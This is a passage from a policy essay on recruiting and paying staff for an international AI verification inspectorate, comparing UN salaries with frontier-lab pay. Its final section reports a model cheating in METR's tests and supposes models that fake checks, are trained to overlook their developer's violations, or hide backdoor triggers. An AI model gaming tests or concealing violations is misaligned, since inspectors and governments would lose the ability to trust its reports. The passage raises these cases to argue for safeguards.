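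An inspectorate with only American and European specialists would look partisan in Beijing. Baker and colleagues mention that a national verification office could avoid this problem for interviews by hiring citizens of third countries. That would be harder for chip analysis, since most third countries have few people who can do it.

### What a course could teach now

No course for AI inspectors seems to exist yet, and the routes into the field mainly produce researchers. For example, Krawec's study, which assessed how 24 IAEA tools might apply to AI, came out of the ERA:AI Fellowship. Such programmes can teach people how inspections work and introduce them to the field, but they do not provide practice in a real data centre.

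Mock inspections would fill that gap and would not require a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a phase of trial data-centre audits and inspections as a step towards an international agency. A company or friendly government could lend a site, as the United States lent the IAEA four reactors in 1962. Trainees could practise counting hardware, finding a hidden server and interviewing engineers who had agreed to lie.

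Analysts could start even sooner. Krawec recommends a public database of information about AI models and chips, based on one the IAEA uses to collect news, scientific papers and other open sources. Each IAEA analyst is responsible for a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Researchers could build the AI database without permission from any state or lab, and new analysts could learn by comparing companies' claims with other evidence.

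Trainers could therefore teach data-centre layout, inventories, seals, cameras, interviewing and the handling of secrets within months, but not yet a dependable way to recognize a faked training run or to work out from network traffic what a group of chips was doing. Participants in the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a basic system, in which developers would declare their work and inspectors would check it with added devices and a secure group of computers. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which describes a system for agreements between rival states, is still a working draft, and its author has invited engineers and policy experts to point out mistakes.

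Experts disagree about how soon the methods will be ready. Harack and colleagues think serious work could make it possible to verify rules for data centres within a few years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for verification built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some groups are building trial equipment to find out. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, one of these groups, calls for more teams to try their own designs and for a team of testers to attack those designs and publish the failures.

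For now, a course on the harder methods would have to teach students to attack and improve unfinished systems. Its instructors would need to revise it often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change enough every 6 to 24 months that inspectors' procedures will need continuous revision. The few dozen people who understand the methods best would have to finish developing them while writing and teaching the course, and an inspectorate would probably want the same people to lead its first teams.

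## Whether an AI verification body could compete with frontier labs for staff

An AI inspectorate of 120 people might need about 40 with rare skills, half of them machine-learning researchers and half hardware-security specialists. On the UN pay scale, even the senior ones would take home less than $200,000 a year in Vienna. Anthropic spends more than $1.2 million a year on its average employee.

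### What the UN and the labs pay

UN professionals receive a base salary, which is the same everywhere, and a "post adjustment" for the local cost of living. The International Civil Service Commission's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* lists base pay from January 2026 as $86,027 to $108,485 for grade P-4 and $103,165 to $126,441 for P-5, the next grade up. These figures are net of the UN's own levy, which staff generally pay instead of national income tax.

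According to ICSC's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026), the post adjustment in March 2026 added 52.1 per cent to base pay in Vienna, 46.8 per cent in The Hague and 90.5 per cent in Geneva. A P-4 inspector at the top of the grade in Vienna would therefore take home about $165,000 ($108,485 × 1.521).

| Employer and post | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN, P-4 in Vienna | $131,000–$165,000 | Salary and post adjustment, after tax |
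| UN, P-5 in Vienna | $157,000–$192,000 | Salary and post adjustment, after tax |
| UN, P-5 in Geneva | $197,000–$241,000 | Salary and post adjustment, after tax |
| METR, member of technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | Advertised base salary, before tax |
| Nvidia, median employee | about $301,000 | Salary and shares, before tax |
| Anthropic, average employee | over $1.2 million | Cost to the company |
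| OpenAI in London, average employee | about $3.1 million | Wages and shares, before tax |

The Anthropic figure comes from Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), which gives a monthly cost per person. That cost may include more than employees receive. The OpenAI figure comes from the company's British accounts for 2025, which IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) summarizes from a Guardian report. OpenAI's 110 London employees received £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares, and their average pay had roughly doubled in a year. Researchers earn the most, and the office also employs sales and marketing staff, so the average is a poor guide to pay in any one job. Even without the shares, though, average pay was about $1.06 million.

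The tax exemption narrows the pay gap but doesn't close it. An Anthropic employee who received $1.2 million and paid half of it in tax would still keep three times as much as the best-paid P-5 in Vienna. UN staff can also get help with rent and their children's education, which matters most to people who would have to move with their families.

The gap is much smaller for hardware specialists. Nvidia told its shareholders that its median employee received about $301,000 in the 2025 financial year. Someone who paid a third of that in tax would keep about $200,000, only slightly more than a senior UN inspector takes home. The best chip-security experts presumably earn well above the median, but an inspectorate would have a better chance of hiring them than of hiring researchers from OpenAI.

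### How the UN sets salaries

UN salaries follow those of civil servants, so they do not rise when the labs pay more. In *Are UN staff actually overpaid?*, the blogger casquebleu traces this rule, called the Noblemaire principle, to a 1921 report on the staff of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The report based salaries on those of the world's best-paid civil services, then the British Empire's, so that the League could recruit from every member state.

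The benchmark for UN professional pay is now the US federal civil service. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) confirmed this in 2025, after finding that Austria and France, the closest alternatives it considered, paid at least 25 per cent less. UN professionals in New York are allowed to take home 110 to 120 per cent of what comparable US officials take home in Washington, and the commission acts if the figure falls to 113 or rises to 117 per cent. It was 117 per cent in 2025, and in February 2026 ICSC held down New York's post adjustment, a cost-of-living supplement, to keep it from going higher. Other cities' adjustments fell in proportion.

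To pay a researcher $500,000 within this system, the UN General Assembly would have to approve a special rate for one profession. An under-secretary-general, among the UN's most senior officials, takes home about $304,000 in New York. But the Assembly had asked for options to lower the permitted range for UN pay, according to FICSA's *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026), a statement by a federation of UN staff associations. In July 2026, the International Civil Service Commission kept the range and ordered a two-year study, but froze net pay in New York in the meantime, according to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026).

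Keeping the new body outside the UN pay system would be easier. The World Bank, which is outside it, pays 30.2 per cent more, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pays 26 per cent more. With the World Bank's premium, a top P-5 in Vienna would earn about $250,000. To pay more than that, the organization would need a treaty that lets its board set staff salaries, and the states funding it would have to agree.

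The treaty would also have to deal with tax. Some countries, including the United States, tax their citizens' UN salaries, and the UN refunds the tax. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, an employee needs $833,000 before tax to keep $500,000. Each taxed specialist would cost an extra $333,000, unless their government paid for the refund.

### The cost of 40 specialists

Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, before any tax refunds, pensions or other benefits. The table compares that with two existing budgets for 2026, using the UN's exchange rates for March. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The OPCW's member states set its whole budget at €82.9 million (full breakdown in OPCW, 2025).

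| Pay for each of the 40 | Total per year | Share of IAEA verification budget | Share of OPCW budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top P-5 salary in Vienna | $7.7 million | 4% | 8% |
| $500,000 | $20 million | 10% | 21% |
| Anthropic's average cost | $48 million | 24% | 50% |
| OpenAI's London average | $124 million | 63% | 130% |

An organization the size of the IAEA could afford the $500,000 salaries, which would cost only about $12 million more in total than UN rates. They would be a serious burden for one the size of the OPCW, because the total bill of $20 million is more than half of what the OPCW spends on verification. Neither could match OpenAI, where $20 million would pay for six average employees in the London office.

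Governments could easily find such sums, but have been reluctant to pay for the inspectorates they already have. The IAEA's 2026 budget is the same in cash terms as the previous year's, a cut of 3.8 per cent after inflation. G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, noted that the draft for 2027 would impose a second cut of the same size. At the end of 2025, member states still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's contributions (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* calls the increase in arrears unprecedented). In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

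A specialist who leaves a lab for a three-year contract will want to know that the salary is secure. An inspectorate could reassure candidates by collecting several years of funding for these posts in advance.

### Borrowing people

If governments lent specialists and kept paying them, the UN pay scale would not matter. UNSCOM used this arrangement to get a team into Iraq within ten weeks. But governments have few AI experts to lend. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study of the United States by the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), found that the federal government's teams were small and overstretched. Most of the expertise was in companies, universities and non-profits. If Britain's AI Security Institute lent ten of its roughly 100 technical staff, it would lose about a tenth of its technical capacity, and the inspected states would still wonder whether the ten were working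 for the verification body or for Britain.

The labs have far more people to lend. US law discourages borrowing from them even for domestic work, because the main scheme for sharing the cost of borrowed staff excludes profit-making companies. An international body could write different rules, but a lab would then be paying someone to inspect it or its competitors. An engineer lent by one lab could also bring back another lab's methods, a risk that worried Canadian officials in 1988 when they considered borrowing from chemical companies. It would be safer to have lent engineers train inspectors or build practice sites, since neither job would show them a competitor's secrets.

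LawAI also expects employers to resist lending people during a crisis, when they need them most.

### Rosters, surge hiring and contractors

A roster would suit university researchers who do not want to give up their careers. UNMOVIC's roster was still largely intact three years after its last inspection. If an AI inspectorate called up 100 researchers for 20 days each a year, it would get 2,000 days of field work, as much as from 20 full-time researchers who each spend 100 days on inspections. The roster would cost $4 million a year at $2,000 a day, which is about the daily rate for a $500,000 salary. Employing the 20 full-time researchers at that salary would cost $10 million.

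The saving is smaller than it looks, because full-time staff would spend the rest of the year analysing results and improving the tests. Working 20 days a year may also be too little to stay familiar with the inspectorate's methods. LawAI proposes a similar US "reserve corps" whose members would train together regularly and have job protection like that of military reservists. An international body could provide the training, but each country would have to pass its own law to protect the jobs.

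LawAI's main concern is surge hiring, which means bringing in outside experts within days or weeks during an emergency. It found that even fast-track US government hiring routinely takes three to six months. Its remedies include a new legal route for hiring AI experts, faster security clearances and contracts that keep experts on retainer. These measures would help an inspectorate that suddenly needed to investigate a suspected secret training run. They would not help much with routine visits, which need the same people month after month. The slowest checks would also have to be done beforehand, so a surge depends on already having something like a roster.

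A verification body's pay scale would not bind contractors, because their own employer sets their salaries. The European AI Office already buys tests from outside groups, although choosing one of them took about nine months. But evaluators such as METR are few and small. If their staff entered data centres as inspectors, states would presumably demand the right to refuse them individually, as they can with an organization's own employees.

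### Hiring younger people, or fewer experts

The pay gap is smaller for people at the start of their careers. A P-3 inspector in Vienna takes home $108,000 to $140,000, which is attractive compared with the pay for a university research post. Young recruits can also be capable, and a 25-year-old leads the British institute's red team.

A new inspectorate would still need experienced people to teach the recruits. Many recruits would probably leave for the labs once trained, taking with them detailed knowledge of how inspectors look for cheating. The OPCW manages with a seven-year limit on service, so an inspectorate can function despite regular departures. But former OPCW inspectors usually cannot earn a million dollars a year at an inspected plant, as former AI inspectors might at a lab.

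The cheapest arrangement may be to keep the rare experts at headquarters to design tests and examine difficult results, and to send technicians on most inspections. A dozen experts at $500,000 each would cost $6 million, and they could work on several inspections a week instead of spending ten days at one site. The technicians could work for ordinary UN salaries.

However, technicians tend to find what the designers told them to look for. They may miss what a specialist would see at once, as UNSCOM's team did at the supposed animal-feed plant. A machine-learning researcher walking through a data centre might notice an odd arrangement of servers that was not on any checklist. Headquarters could reduce this risk by sending an expert on a few randomly chosen visits, so that a cheating operator could not count on meeting only technicians.

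### Shares, job offers and secrets

Candidates from the labs would bring conflicts of interest that nuclear inspectors seldom have, because many own shares or options in their employer. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out $14 billion worth.

The inspectorate would have to require its staff to sell all their shares in AI developers, and probably in chip companies too. Barring inspectors from visiting their former employer would not be enough, because someone who still owned Anthropic shares could profit from a damaging finding against OpenAI. Employees of a private lab may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale, so appointments might have to wait for the next one. LawAI points out that such rules are especially unattractive to people joining for a short time. A roster member who serves 20 days a year is unlikely to give up valuable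 shares for the job, which is another reason to fill the roster from universities.

Inspectors' temptation to go easy on a future employer is harder to control. A cooling-off period would bar departing inspectors from working for any inspected company for, say, two years. But AI changes so fast that two years away could seriously damage a researcher's career, and the rule would put off some of the best applicants.

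The inspectorate could pay departing specialists during their two-year cooling-off period. If the 40 specialists stayed for five years on average, eight would leave each year, and 16 would be in the cooling-off period at any time. Paying each of them $250,000 a year would cost $4 million a year. That would add a fifth to the specialists' salary bill, but it seems a fair price for inspectors who have less to gain from pleasing a lab.

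Companies would worry about inspectors taking their secrets. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fill a large set of files, so operators can guard against their theft by keeping inspectors' devices outside and showing inspectors only test results. But a clever training method may be short enough to remember, and searching inspectors as they leave would not detect it. Secrecy agreements would help, but inspectors with diplomatic-style immunity might be hard to sue or prosecute. The treaty would have to specify when the organization must lift that immunity.

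Ordinary security vetting would not ensure that China accepted an inspector. American clearances go only to US citizens, and LawAI reports that the highest ones can take over a year. Beijing would be unlikely to take an American clearance as evidence that an inspector was trustworthy, and might even refuse the inspector because of it. If half of the 40 specialists were American and China rejected all the Americans, only 20 would be left for Chinese sites. An inspectorate that hired the best candidates without regard to nationality could end up with specialists it couldn't use where it most needed them. A good hardware expert from Singapore or Switzerland might therefore be more useful than a slightly better American one.

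### Why recruitment might be easier than the salaries suggest

Some people would take the job because they believe in it. The open letter of July 2026 suggests that many lab employees are worried. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's safety leaders resigned, saying that AI companies were nowhere near careful enough. The British institute has shown that some people will accept a large pay cut. An inspectorate needs only 20 machine-learning researchers, and LawAI says frontier companies employ hundreds on safety and security alone.

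METR has a similar mission to a verification body and pays much more than the UN, but it still reports a staff shortage. Researchers worried about AI can also stay at a lab and try to make its models safer, which many presumably think is more useful than counting chips. The mission of a verification body will probably attract enough applicants to start a corps of inspectors, though perhaps not enough to choose only the best or to replace them every few years.

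The labs' high pay can even help an inspectorate recruit, because some lab employees have already sold enough shares that they no longer need a high salary. The United Nations' *Salaries and related allowances* page lists "one-dollar-a-year contracts" among its employment policies, and these could suit them. Ian Hogarth of the British institute, for example, is a wealthy person who took public work. Such people could be very valuable as the first heads of technical teams, but relying on them for ten-day trips to data centres would be unwise, since they can leave whenever the work becomes tedious.

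Prestige and access are less certain to attract staff. The IAEA gets at least ten applications for every inspector post, but it is long established. The European AI Office was new and, despite its legal powers, was slow to find a scientific adviser. Access to unreleased models does seem to help the British institute recruit. Inspectors might see even more, but they could publish much less of it, and researchers build their reputations by publishing. An inspectorate could let them publish their work on verification methods, which would also allow outsiders to find mistakes in those methods.

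The most hopeful argument is that an agreement to slow or stop training would make lab staff easier to recruit. Labs would need fewer researchers to plan large training runs, and their shares would probably fall. Shares made up about two thirds of average pay at OpenAI's London office in 2025. If their value halved, average pay would fall by a third, to about $2.1 million, still more than four times the proposed $500,000.

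An agreement that slows training could make the second group of inspectors easier to recruit, but probably not the first. The OPCW began training inspectors before its treaty took effect, and an AI inspectorate would want to do the same, so it would be recruiting while the labs were still racing and paying high salaries. Even after an agreement slowed training, the labs might keep the researchers it freed up and have them work on safety, products or making existing models cheaper to run.

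### AI systems in place of experts

AI could reduce the number of specialists an inspectorate needs. If the trend METR has charted continues, the length of the tasks AI can complete will grow almost fivefold in the sixteen months the IAEA needs to hire and train an inspector. An inspectorate that planned its staff around today's AI could easily hire too many people for work that AI would soon do.

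The tasks best suited to automation are those whose results someone can check. An AI system could compare a company's hardware list with its purchase records, search network logs or write the code to repeat part of a training run. A person can then confirm that the flagged serial numbers differ or that the code works. If this let one specialist do the work of two, the inspectorate would need 20 specialists instead of 40 and save $10 million a year, less the cost of computing.

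It is less clear that AI can replace a researcher's judgement about whether a strange result is cheating or noise. The labs use AI for more and more of their research, but they control much of the evidence about how well it performs, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment showed. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is another reason for caution. An AI assistant that pretended to have checked a training run would be worse than no assistant, because the inspectors would stop checking the run themselves.

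The strongest AI systems also come from the companies under inspection. A developer could train a model to overlook the developer's own violations, and a rival government would suspect this even if it were false. A lab might also refuse to let the inspectorate run its model on isolated computers, and the inspectorate could hardly send confidential evidence to the lab's servers instead.

The inspectorate could download open-weight models and run them itself, which would keep its evidence confidential, but it would still have to trust the models' developers. To check the models, it could give the same evidence to one American and one Chinese model and have a person examine every disagreement. It could also plant violations in practice data and see which models found them. Neither method would reliably expose a model that behaved well until it encountered a signal known only to its developer.

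Human experts could recheck a random sample of an AI model's work, much as inspectors would sample chips. That would catch a model that makes frequent errors, but it could miss the single false result needed to hide one illegal training run, so the inspectorate would still want its own researchers to examine the largest runs.
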